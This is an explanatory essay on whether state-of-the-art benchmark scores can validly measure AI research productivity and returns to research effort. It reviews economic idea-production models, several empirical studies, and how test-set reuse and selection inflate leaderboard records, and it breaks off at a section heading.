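# Whether benchmark leaderboard gains are a valid output measure for research progress

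## What does it mean to measure research progress by benchmark scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers ordinarily use to compare AI systems and methods. Economists and forecasters also use benchmarks to estimate how productive AI research is. They treat the rise in the best score over the years as a measure of the research's output and compare it with the effort that went in. Takeoff forecasts use these estimates to predict how fast AI capabilities will grow once AI does much of AI research. Whether benchmark scores can support the productivity estimates depends on what they measure and on which feature of the scores the estimates use.

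### Benchmarks and the state-of-the-art curve

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark has four components: a problem to solve, a dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by their score. The evaluation part, or test set, is only for scoring, and developers are supposed to keep it out of a system's training and tuning.

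One example is MNIST, a benchmark from 1998. The task is to name the handwritten digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey image. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a system identifies correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved. Benchmarks for language models appear similar. MMLU, whose results technology executives cite to shareholders, is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions (Hardt, 2025, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*).

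The state-of-the-art curve plots the best score reported up to each date. If the best new system on some benchmark scores 90% in the first year, 88% in the second and 95% in the third, the curve runs 90, 90, 95. It can never fall, because a lower score doesn't replace the record. Since the curve is a maximum over all submitted systems, it depends on how many systems people tried as well as how good they were.

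In the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence agency that paid for much of early AI research, adopted a way to measure progress that became known as the Common Task Framework: a concrete problem, public training data, and scoring on data the systems had not seen. Researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within a few years, and the agency's staff had no good way to judge whether anyone was getting closer.

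If the test examples are independent of the systems, are drawn independently from one population, and are numerous enough, then a system's average error on the test set is a good estimate of its average error on fresh examples from that population. A score on a test set of digits, for example, can support a claim about how well a system would read more digits of the same kind. A claim that the field is getting better at recognising images needs more support. Freiesleben and Zezulka express this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. On this account, validity belongs to the inference and not to the benchmark, so the same scores can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another.

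### Why economists need a measure of output

Productivity is output divided by input. Both are easy to count for a car factory. In research, the input can be roughly counted, but the output is ideas, which nobody knows how to count.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to get round this. It takes a technology with a long performance record, calls its performance A, and defines a unit of ideas as whatever raises A by a fixed percentage. The flow of new ideas is then the growth rate of A, and research productivity is that growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives fuller calculations.

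The effective number of researchers is spending on research divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years, even if part of the money went on equipment.

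Computer chips are their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady 35% a year. From 1971 to 2014, the effective number of researchers at semiconductor firms and their equipment suppliers rose by a factor of 18. If research productivity had stayed constant, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by the end as at the start, but its growth rate was the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

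The direction of this result is robust, but its size depends on how research spending is counted. Research productivity falls by a factor of 8 when Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and by a factor of 347 when they count Intel alone. They set out to test whether research productivity is constant, and it plainly isn't, so the difference matters little for their purpose. It matters more to a forecaster who needs the actual number.

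Measuring progress in percentages is also disputed. Clancy notes that between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from around 100 bushels to around 150. Growth thus slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. Ideas about corn became harder to find if progress is measured in percentages, but not if it is measured in bushels. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the chip result, makes the same objection, arguing that a chip is about 32 million times as dense after 25 doublings as in the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording, saying that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

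### The Jones law and the returns to research effort

To get from a record of inputs and outputs to a forecast, economists need an idea production function, an equation that relates research effort and the existing stock of ideas to the growth of research output. The usual choice is due to Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind the chip study, who proposed it in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate such equations, write it as

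(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of output A at time t. On the right:

- I is research effort, for instance the effective number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) gives the returns to adding effort at a given moment. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice the growth, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) gives the effect of past progress. If β is above 0, each further percentage gain is harder to get than the last.
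- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace and absorbs the units.

Now suppose that output and effort both grow at steady exponential rates, g_A and g_I. The left-hand side is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. Its logarithm is log θ − β log A + λ log I, and the rate of change of a constant is zero. Differentiating with respect to time therefore gives

−β g_A + λ g_I = 0, and hence r = λ/β = g_A/g_I.

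The ratio r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (In steady exponential growth, cumulative and yearly effort grow at the same rate, so either can be used.) For chips, r is 35 divided by 6.8, or about 5. Cumulative research effort took about ten years to double, and chip density doubled five times in that period.

The r for chips, which is the quantity required for takeoff forecasts, is far higher than that of the American economy as a whole. Across the economy, productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, which makes r about 0.27. Research productivity in chips had one of the steeper falls that Bloom and colleagues found because research effort there grew so fast. The falling returns to each researcher were mild compared with the progress made.

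*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, models a case in which AI has taken over AI research and the stock of computers is fixed. Research effort (I) then rises in proportion to software quality (A), and substituting A for I turns the growth rate into θA^(λ−β). If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement speeds up the next, which is a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each improvement contributes less to the next and progress slows.

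Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input, and it can go wrong even with good data. They try it on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measure output by converting its playing strength into an efficiency factor, and input by counting the test runs its developers complete each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives r = 2.4. But neither series grew at a steady rate. When they fit the full equation to the same data, allowing for random jumps, they get an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The naive figure is nearly three times this estimate and well above the threshold of 1. The better estimate is probably below 1, but it is too uncertain to rule out 1.

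### When nobody knows the right inputs or outputs

Stockfish is a favourable case because its developers log everything. Erdil and colleagues argue that in other cases it is often unclear which data series belong in the equation, and they consider this problem largely intractable with current methods.

Research inputs are hard to measure. The effort behind a chess program could include only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count starts from almost nothing and so grows much faster, which lowers r. Other inputs are easy to miss. If software improves partly because researchers have more computing power for their experiments, an analyst who counts only the researchers will credit them with gains that came from the computing power. Spending can overstate growth in effort, because when a field is already large,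 doubling the budget partly bids up salaries, so real effort less than doubles. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not construct a research series that covered electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

Ideally, we could use the data to choose an input measure. At a minimum, a measure should predict progress better than no input measure does, which in the equation means that we should be able to reject λ = 0. We can for Stockfish (p = 0.004), but not for the American economy (p = 0.13), even though its series run for more than sixty years. It is hard to believe that research has no effect on productivity, but the evidence for an effect has to come from somewhere other than these series.

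Economy-wide studies measure research output by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not account for. Economists infer it from a model rather than observe it, so their estimates change with the model and its data. Productivity in China grew by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004 according to one set of output figures, but hardly grew at all according to another. The same research effort would therefore appear quite productive or nearly useless, depending on the figures used.

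Software efficiency also has no single growth rate when gains differ across tasks, only an average over whichever tasks are chosen. A new method may save a great deal of computing in large applications and little in small ones, and progress may be faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broader one. Benchmark scores have the advantage of being observed directly, unlike total factor productivity, but forecasters still have to infer the ability they care about.

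### What a valid output measure needs

Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula does not specify which assumptions connect the scores to the conclusion. A conclusion about r depends on four assumptions.

1. The measure tracks the ability of interest.
2. Its scale makes growth rates meaningful.
3. The instrument stays the same over time.
4. The gains come from the research counted as input.

Chip density does fairly well by this standard. A transistor counted in 1971 is still a transistor in 2014, so the instrument has not changed. The scale has a true zero, and "twice as many" means the same thing everywhere on it. Density is a weaker measure if the ability of interest is computing in general. Clancy reports an objection from Kressel, another contributor to the OECD volume, that packing in more transistors is only one way to make a better chip, and that much research now goes into saving energy.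 This objection matters for measuring progress in computing, but not for measuring progress in transistor density alone.

Each of the four conditions is harder to meet with benchmark scores. MNIST measures how well a system reads isolated digits, and testing it on more digits would not show how much a gain reflects progress in machine vision generally. The measurement can also change while the test questions stay the same, if later systems get more attempts, better prompts or extra tools.

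The growth a benchmark shows depends on the scale used to measure it. A move from 98.7% to 99.87% on MNIST raises accuracy by little more than 1% but cuts the number of errors by a factor of ten, and the benchmark doesn't determine which of these is the growth of A. Erdil and colleagues face the same choice between a series X, its logarithm and its exponential. They pick the version on which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponentially growing output. For Stockfish, they count a gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, as one doubling, because it is worth about as much as a doubling of computing speed. The rule is sensible but a little circular, since it picks the scale on which the Jones law ought to hold and then uses that law to estimate r. For chess, the conversion between Elo points and computing speed at least provides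 an independent check, but most benchmarks have no equivalent.

The requirement that gains come from the counted research needs particular care when a forecaster asks whether r exceeds 1. Bloom and colleagues discuss spillovers, such as a discovery in materials science that happens to improve chips. They point out that spillovers do not threaten their finding that research productivity declined, because uncounted outside help makes research look more productive than it was. But the same help pushes the forecaster's estimate of r upwards, so r could appear to exceed 1 when it does not.

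### Level, growth and acceleration

Much of the case for benchmarks concerns ranking models, which is less demanding than measuring growth. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) criticizes benchmarks as measurements of language models, but it agrees with Hardt that they can reliably rank models trained on the same data, and that these rankings often carry over to related tasks. A ranking requires only that the better system gets the higher score. Stretching or squeezing the scale can change the growth rate without changing the order. So a good record at ranking is weak evidence that a benchmark can measure growth.

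Beyond rankings, one might read a series of scores for its level, its growth rate, or a change in its growth rate. Errors affect these three differently. The main error of concern here is score inflation, the part of a score that does not reflect ability on the kind of task the benchmark represents. For example, a system has an inflated score if it saw some of the test questions in training.

Suppose true ability, on a scale where growth rates make sense, is 100, 200 and 400 in three successive years, and inflation multiplies every value by 1.5. The measured series is then 150, 300 and 600. It overstates ability by half, which matters when deciding whether a system is good enough for some job, but its growth rate is exactly right because both series double every year. In symbols, if the measured series is cA and c is constant, its logarithm is log c + log A, and the constant disappears on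 differentiation. Proof of inflation, even of large inflation, is therefore an objection to an estimate of r only if the inflation changed over time. If c grows, the measured growth rate is g_A + g_c, where g_c is the growth bias.

Suppose next that inflation does grow, and supplies a third of all measured growth in every period. Here is an invented case in which research effort and true output both speed up by half between two long periods, each with steady growth:

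| | First period | Second period | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output growth per year | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Measured output growth per year | 30% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Growth of research effort per year | 25% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| True r | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Measured r | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |

The acceleration ratio, growth in the second period divided by growth in the first, is 1.5 for both the true and the measured figures, because the bias multiplies both growth rates by the same factor and cancels. It does not cancel from r, because it inflates the growth of output but not the growth of research effort. Measured r is 1.2 but true r is 0.8, so a forecaster who trusted the scores would predict accelerating progress where the Jones law implies a slowdown.

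The bias cancels out only if it is a constant share of growth. If it instead adds a constant 10 percentage points a year, true rates of 20% and 30% are measured as 30% and 40%, and the acceleration falls from 1.5 to 1.33. If true growth stays at 20% but the 10 points are added only in the second period, perhaps because test questions began to leak into training data, measured growth rises from 20% to 30%, a false acceleration of 1.5.

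## Which studies have used leaderboards as a measure of research output, and what did they find?

Three studies have compared leaderboard gains with the effort behind them, and two more have examined how leaderboard records are broken. The studies use different measures of input, and one study's output measure is close to another's input measure.

### More authors, no faster progress

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, tests whether progress per researcher is falling in machine learning, as Bloom and colleagues did for computer chips. According to Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the dissertation measures input as the number of different people who published on a topic, using a database of journal articles and a preprint server, and output as progress on widely accepted benchmarks, with 56 measures for computer vision alone. The number of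 vision researchers grew about tenfold, but scores rose no faster than before, so the improvement per researcher fell roughly tenfold. The dissertation reports the same pattern for language processing and for machine learning on graphs (data about networks, such as links between people or atoms).

Measured research productivity may have declined because researchers turned to goals that the benchmarks do not measure. Clancy addresses this objection for corn, where research effort grew by a factor of 6 to 20. If researchers were as productive as ever, the share of research aimed at higher yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%, which Clancy finds hard to believe. The same calculation for computer vision requires a fall of about 90%. That is a little easier to believe, because many vision researchers work on other problems, such as generating images or reading X-rays, and are not trying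 to make image classifiers more accurate. Still, only a very large shift could explain the whole decline.

Two other errors make the decline look too small. A headcount leaves out computing power, which also grew, so improvement per unit of total input fell by more than improvement per author. Growing score inflation would have made progress look faster than it was. Neither error therefore casts much doubt on the finding that productivity fell. But a forecaster can't infer from that finding whether r is above 1, since in chips productivity fell steeply while r stayed well above 1.

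### One index for thousands of benchmarks

Systems master a single benchmark within a few years, so anyone who wants a long time series has to join several benchmarks together. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) cites a 2021 report that found gains in computer vision were flattening, while language systems were outpacing the available tests.

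*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) measures research output with an Aggregate State of the Art Index, which Douglas and Verstyuk liken to a stock market index. Their data come from Papers With Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers and ranked them by benchmark. They use 8,858 task-dataset pairs, only 1,106 of which have ten or more results.

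They calculate the index day by day:

1. For every benchmark with a new record, they work out the proportional improvement. If the metric is an accuracy, this is the new score divided by the old record, minus 1. If it is a loss, such as an error rate, it is the share of the old loss that the new system removed.
2. They average these improvements, giving more weight to benchmarks with more results so far.
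3. They multiply the average by the number of improvements that day, and divide by the number of benchmarks added during the past year.
4. They raise the index by the resulting percentage.

Finally, they take the logarithm and set the series to 1 in 2009, when the collection reached 50 benchmarks.

Suppose new results break the records on two benchmarks in one day. One benchmark, with 30 results, goes from 80% to 84%, a relative gain of 5%. The other, with 10 results, goes from 50% to 60%, a relative gain of 20%. The average gain, weighted by number of results, is 8.75%. If 500 new benchmarks appeared in the past year, the index rises by 8.75% × 2/500, or 0.035%.

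Douglas and Verstyuk want the index to capture the arrival of new benchmarks as well as progress on old ones. New benchmarks raise it because they offer new records to break, often by wide margins. The index's main attraction is that it can keep growing after every older benchmark has hit its ceiling. But it can also grow if people keep creating tests and making the easy early gains on them, even if systems aren't becoming more capable in general.

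Because the third step also counts new benchmarks in the divisor, the index grows faster in a year with few of them. In the example, 250 new benchmarks instead of 500 would double the day's growth to 0.07%, with the same two records. Douglas and Verstyuk chose this divisor so that obsolete benchmarks would not slow the index's growth forever. They also define versions that divide by all benchmarks to date or do not divide at all. On the example day, the undivided version with the same weights would rise by 8.75%.

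The size of an improvement depends on how people report the result. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% counts as an improvement of about 1% if the leaderboard lists accuracy, but 50% if it lists error rates. The doubling time of an index built from these percentages therefore depends partly on reporting conventions, and a doubling of the index doesn't mean that any particular quantity has doubled.

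### Why benchmarks outran papers

Douglas and Verstyuk found that papers and patents on AI doubled about every ten years, while benchmark measures, including the index and the ratings of chess programs, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They explain the slower rate with an equation in which output depends on computing power K and the number of workers L:

Y = B K^0.2 L^0.8

B is a productivity term that fluctuates around a constant level. The exponents come from American industry accounts, in which pay makes up about 80% of the value added by research and development firms. Taking them from there rather than fitting them to AI data is a strength. Computing power doubled about every two years, so computing power raised to the power 0.2 doubled about every ten, which matches the growth of papers and patents.

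The equation cannot be used to estimate r, however, because it assumes that doubling both inputs doubles output, which fixes r at 1 for an output such as the index. It also uses the level of the index where one would expect a yearly flow of new results. Papers are such a flow, but a record carries over from year to year. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that if both inputs shrank for a year, the equation would show a rise in productivity because the record could not fall.

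Some of the gap between benchmarks and papers arises because the data cover different periods. The series for papers and patents go back decades, but the comparison with the index has only 14 yearly observations. Since 2012, patents have grown about as fast as the benchmarks. Timing does not explain the chess result, however, because chess ratings start well before the modern era of AI.

A paper count is a doubtful measure of output. Clancy's OECD review reports that the number of scientific papers grew over the last century mostly because the number of authors grew just as fast. Papers per author were stable through the twentieth century and have risen slightly since. The number of papers therefore roughly tracks the number of researchers, which Besiroglu's dissertation uses as its input. Someone who measures output in papers and effort in authors will find an r near 1 regardless of what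 the researchers discover.

In science as a whole, the gap is reversed, with publications outpacing measured progress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways to measure research productivity, which do not rise and fall together. It cites Kapoor and Narayanan, who describe a "production-progress gap": the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude in a century, while measures of disruption and breakthroughs have flattened. AI may be an exception, with real progress faster than its literature suggests, or the benchmarks may be measuring something other than research.

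Computing power is the obvious candidate for explaining the gap. Douglas and Verstyuk measure it by investment across the whole American computing sector, and assume that AI's share stayed constant. They doubt this assumption, noting that the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3% to 18% of American investment in computer equipment between 2010 and 2022. They also cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models doubled every six months over those years. If AI's total computing power grew that fast, the exponent of 0.2 implies that output doubled every 2.5 years, which is about the rate of progress on the benchmarks. Growth in computing power could therefore account for nearly the whole gap. The calculation is rough, because the computation used to train one leading model is not the same as the computing power of the whole field.

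Whether the naive r is above or below 1 then depends on the choice of input. If effort grew like the sector's computing power, doubling every two years, the index doubled 0.7 to 0.8 times for each doubling of effort. If effort grew like the number of papers, the index doubled 3.3 to 4 times. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because the periods differ and each figure leaves out an input, but the range shows that we can learn little about r from the benchmark series alone.

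### Separating computing power from researchers

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) avoids much of this trouble by studying individual models. It covers 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 and tested on either ImageNet, where a system classifies pictures into 1,000 kinds of object, or MS COCO, where it locates objects in a scene.

They do not use the raw score as output. They assume that accuracy P depends on an underlying level of technology A through

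P = A/(1 + A), so that A = P/(1 − P).

A is thus the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, but A can grow without limit. The growth of technology between an old accuracy P₀ and a new one P₁ is the change in the logarithm of A:

log(P₁/P₀) + log((1 − P₀)/(1 − P₁))

The first term is the proportional gain in accuracy and the second is the proportional cut in errors. A rise from 80% to 85% gives 0.06 + 0.29 = 0.35, and a rise from 95% to 96% gives 0.01 + 0.22 = 0.23. On MNIST, the move from 98.7% to 99.87% multiplies A by about ten, so near the ceiling this scale mostly reflects the proportional cut in errors. Besiroglu and colleagues defend it partly because it implies a power law between computation and error, which experiments on scaling up models have repeatedly found.

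Besiroglu and colleagues measured each model's gain as its improvement over a baseline. Papers usually report such a comparison, but a team can make its own model look better by choosing a weak baseline. Besiroglu and colleagues instead surveyed the baselines used in the literature and took their median performance.

The inputs they measured were the computation in the model's final training run and the quality of the research team, which they call human capital. To estimate human capital, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning publications to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' records. On papers held out from training, the estimates accounted for more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes. The estimates still reflect reputation as well as skill, since well-known authors attract citations.

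With both benchmarks pooled, 1% more computation was associated with a 0.15% to 0.18% larger gain, and 1% more human capital with a 0.28% to 0.30% larger gain. Doubling computation therefore corresponded to a gain over the baseline only about 11% to 13% larger. By these estimates, a firm doing such research should still spend about 34% to 37% of its budget on computing, or between 29% and 44% when the two benchmarks are estimated separately. In most American science and engineering, equipment takes less than 20% of the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that if deep learning spread through all research, American productivity growth would rise from an average of 1.2% a year to between 2.1% and 2.4%.

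That forecast depends heavily on the benchmark. The ImageNet estimates alone imply growth of 1.6% to 1.8%, while the MS COCO estimates imply about twice as much, 3.1% to 3.9%. The difference between the underlying budget shares is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but the data don't show which benchmark better represents research in general.

Comparing models from the same year partly protects against score inflation. If inflation makes every gain in a given year 20% too large, the statistical model attributes it to the year, and the estimates for computation and human capital are unaffected. The comparison does not protect against inflation that grows with computation. Teams with more computing power can tune their models more, but the data include only the final training run, so the benefit of that tuning is wrongly credited to the final run's computation. Besiroglu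 and colleagues say they do not know whether larger projects spend proportionally more on trial runs. They also point out that papers that report their computation probably used more of it and were more successful, which would exaggerate the returns to computation, though they expect this bias to be small.

The same design prevents the study from measuring how much harder ideas become to find. Past progress has the same effect on new progress for all models of one year, so the year term absorbs it. This effect is β in the Jones law, and r cannot be calculated without it. For their growth forecast, Besiroglu and colleagues take β from earlier studies of other kinds of research.

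### How records fall

The two remaining studies help explain what makes up a state-of-the-art curve, though neither estimates an idea production function. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) linked about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks to the papers and institutions behind them, to study how entrants, from universities to the largest technology companies, respond to their own and one another's results. Competitors who watch the leaderboard do not make independent attempts, which affects how a run of records should be interpreted.

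Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, prove that if each new system were an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and researchers made draws at a constant rate, each wait for a new record would typically be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Waits would lengthen because each record is harder to beat than the last. A record in the top 10% of the distribution would take ten attempts to beat on average, and the next, typically in the top 5%, would take twenty. On real benchmarks, the waits stay constant or lengthen slowly. A growing number of attempts could account for the difference, but a tenfold increase would offset only two or three of these 2.7-fold increases. Luck in repeated draws is therefore a poor explanation of a long run of records, and later systems are better than earlier ones, at least on the test in question.

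Erdil and Sevilla mainly study the size of each improvement. They began with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game fastest, because it has far longer series of records than machine learning. In 25 categories with at least 50 records each, improvements shrank according to a power law, with the size of the nth improvement roughly proportional to 1/n.

Erdil and Sevilla then measured 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks from Papers With Code, up to November 2021, on the same log-odds scale that Besiroglu and colleagues use. The size of the nth improvement was roughly proportional to n^(−0.57), so the tenth was typically about a quarter as large as the first. Because earlier improvements tend to be larger, a steady supply of new benchmarks keeps Douglas and Verstyuk's index growing. Erdil and Sevilla also left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and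 predicted it with an average error of 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change.

But a rival model, in which improvements shrink exponentially, did almost as well, with an error of 17.3%. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements and most had only a few, so Erdil and Sevilla could not establish which model is right and are confident only that returns diminish. The difference matters a great deal for long-run forecasts. If improvements shrink like n^(−0.57), their sum grows without limit and the error rate approaches zero, whereas if they shrink exponentially, the sum approaches a fixed value and progress on the benchmark stops short of perfection.

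They also infer from the slow shrinkage that benchmarks were still far from their ceilings. This assumes the power law holds, and the data end in 2021.

Individual records vary widely around the trend. Within the middle 95% of improvements at a given point, the largest is about 54 times the smallest, and roughly one improvement in fifty is ten times as large as its recent predecessors. A single new paper can therefore greatly change a growth rate estimated from a few records. An apparent acceleration on one benchmark is weak evidence unless progress on other benchmarks speeds up too.

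In Erdil and Sevilla's power law, n is the number of records rather than years or researchers, so the law doesn't directly measure productivity. They also tried to fit a Jones-type equation to the speedrunning data, but it fitted poorly even with plentiful records and a clear measure of performance. Speedrunning isn't AI research, however.

### Which validity conditions the studies test

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson provide the best test of whether gains come from the research being counted, because they estimate the contributions of computation and researchers separately. Douglas and Verstyuk include both, but they have to assume that AI's share of the computing sector is constant, and their own evidence counts against this. The 2020 dissertation counts only people. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trace results to the groups that produced them, which is a step towards matching outputs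 with inputs. Erdil and Sevilla don't measure effort.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson argue for a log-odds scale. Erdil and Sevilla use the same scale and deliberately try no other, to avoid fitting their method to the data. Their forecasts succeed on it, but that does not make it the right scale for measuring growth. Douglas and Verstyuk mix proportional gains in accuracy with proportional cuts in error and assume the two are comparable.

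It is mostly an assumption that the scores track a wider ability. The dissertation finds the same decline in three fields, so the decline is not specific to one test. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson cite earlier work in which methods that succeeded on ImageNet also helped with language, audio and games. This supports the claim that improvements on one benchmark carry over to other tasks, but not that those tasks improve at the same rate. Douglas and Verstyuk check their index against papers and patents, which is a weak test when the number of papers largely follows the number of authors. The two studies of records hardly need the assumption, because they are about the scores themselves.

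The studies do least to test whether the measure itself stayed the same over time. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson noted which models had extra training data or altered test images, and Douglas and Verstyuk let the set of benchmarks change by design. All five studies use the scores that developers reported, often on test sets that researchers had been using for years.

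## Does reusing the same test set create false progress?

CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, according to Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and researchers ran many more tests than they published. Under classical statistics, the test pictures should have been kept from researchers, but anyone could download them.

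Reusing a test set can raise the top score in two ways without any system getting better. The first is selection. When many systems are scored on the same test, the top score is usually partly due to luck, even if every team submits once and never looks at the leaderboard. The second is adaptive overfitting, in which researchers see how earlier methods scored, choose their next ones accordingly, and gradually fit them to the particular questions on the test. This requires feedback, but in theory it can inflate the top score far more than selection.

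### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a system would correctly answer 90% of all questions of some kind. Its score on a test of n questions varies around 90% with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so a single score is quite accurate.

Now suppose 1,000 teams submit one system each, every system has a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and the systems make their mistakes independently. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard errors above the mean, so the record should be about 91%. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, calculate 90.96% for this case. The record is about 1 point above the true accuracy, even though no team has adapted its system to the test set.

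The effect is larger on small tests. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points. The best of 100 independent systems scores about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, which is about 4.5 points too high.

Møllersen and Holsbø's title comes from an imaginary contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. A single guesser has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 guessers, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them does, and an organiser who looked only at the winner might conclude that someone had learned to predict coin tosses.

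This inflation grows slowly as more teams take part, which limits its effect on a growth rate. On a test of 3,000 questions, if every system has a true accuracy of 90%, the record is on average 1.35 points too high with 100 systems, 1.73 with 1,000 and 1.96 with 5,000. Fifty times as many systems add only 0.6 points. Selection can therefore produce some false progress when a benchmark is new, but it can't keep a state-of-the-art curve climbing for years. Erdil and Sevilla likewise argue that luck in repeated draws is a poor explanation of a long run of records.

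Luck inflates the record more near the ceiling if progress is measured in log-odds, as it is in several of the studies above. With 3,000 questions and 1,000 systems, the record is 2.1 points too high when true accuracy is 85% and 1.2 points too high when it is 95%, but in log-odds the inflation rises from 0.17 to 0.30. The true gain from 85% to 95%, which is 1.21 in log-odds, would therefore appear as 1.34, making measured growth and the measured r about 10% too high.

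These figures hold only if systems make independent mistakes, which real ones don't. If two systems succeed and fail on the same questions, they get the same score, so the second can't raise the record. A thousand identical copies of one system would therefore produce no selection bias. In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulations with 3,000 questions, a realistic correlation between systems cuts the inflation from 1.73 points to 1.40. If the systems also differ somewhat in true ability, so that many entrants need extra luck to win, it falls to 1.01.

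Møllersen and Holsbø suggest that selection matters most in young fields, where teams try very different models, and less in mature fields, where most teams use variants of the same one. If they are right, selection bias shrinks as a field matures, so the state-of-the-art curve slightly understates improvement. Luck can also hide real progress for a while. On the 3,000-question test with 1,000 equally good rivals, a new system with a true accuracy of about 91.1% would be significantly better by the usual standard, but would have only a 10% chance of reaching the record typically set by luck.

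They also estimate the inflation in three contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. To do this, they move the teams' scores closer to a common value until simulated contests reproduce the observed record.

- In a contest to predict obesity risk, with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test cases, the winner scored 91.16%. They put the true best accuracy at about 90.5%.
- In a contest to detect melanoma, the winner scored 0.949, where a score is the chance that the system ranks a random cancerous image above a random harmless one. The estimate is only 0.899. Fewer than 2% of the images showed cancer, so the score depended on few cases. They treated the teams as independent here, which exaggerates the correction.
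- In a contest to identify diseases of cassava leaves, the winner's lead was too large for luck to be a likely explanation.

### How feedback makes things worse

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs nothing but a leaderboard. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so that no system can truly do better than 50%. The attacker proceeds as follows:

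1. Submit many random lists of answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored 50% or better.
3. On each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random lists, the luckiest single list would score about 52.6%. By a rough calculation, the final list would score about 61%, but it would still get only 50% on new questions.

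The general error bounds show the same contrast. Suppose researchers choose k models before anyone sees a score. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one model's score misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of the k scores is that far off is at most k times as large:

2k exp(−2ε²n)

If we fix this probability at a small value and solve for ε, we get an error of order √(log k / n). Because of the logarithm, the error grows slowly as more models are tested.

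The argument fails if researchers choose each model after seeing the earlier scores, because the bound must then cover every model they might have tested. A score on n questions can take n + 1 values, so a researcher who follows a fixed strategy could test any of up to (n + 1)^(k−1) models in round k, depending on the earlier scores. The logarithm of that number is roughly k log n. Using it in place of log k gives an error bound of about √(k/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. The voting attack shows that errors of this size can occur.

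For a test with 10,000 questions, ignoring constants, the bound for 1,000 models is about 0.03 if researchers fix the models in advance and 0.32 if they adapt. For 10,000 models, it is still about 0.03 in the first case but reaches 1 in the second, so the scores guarantee nothing about true accuracy. If real benchmarks came close to the adaptive bound, every new batch of submissions would inflate scores further, and a growing field would appear to progress even if its methods did not improve.

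### Leaderboards that reveal less

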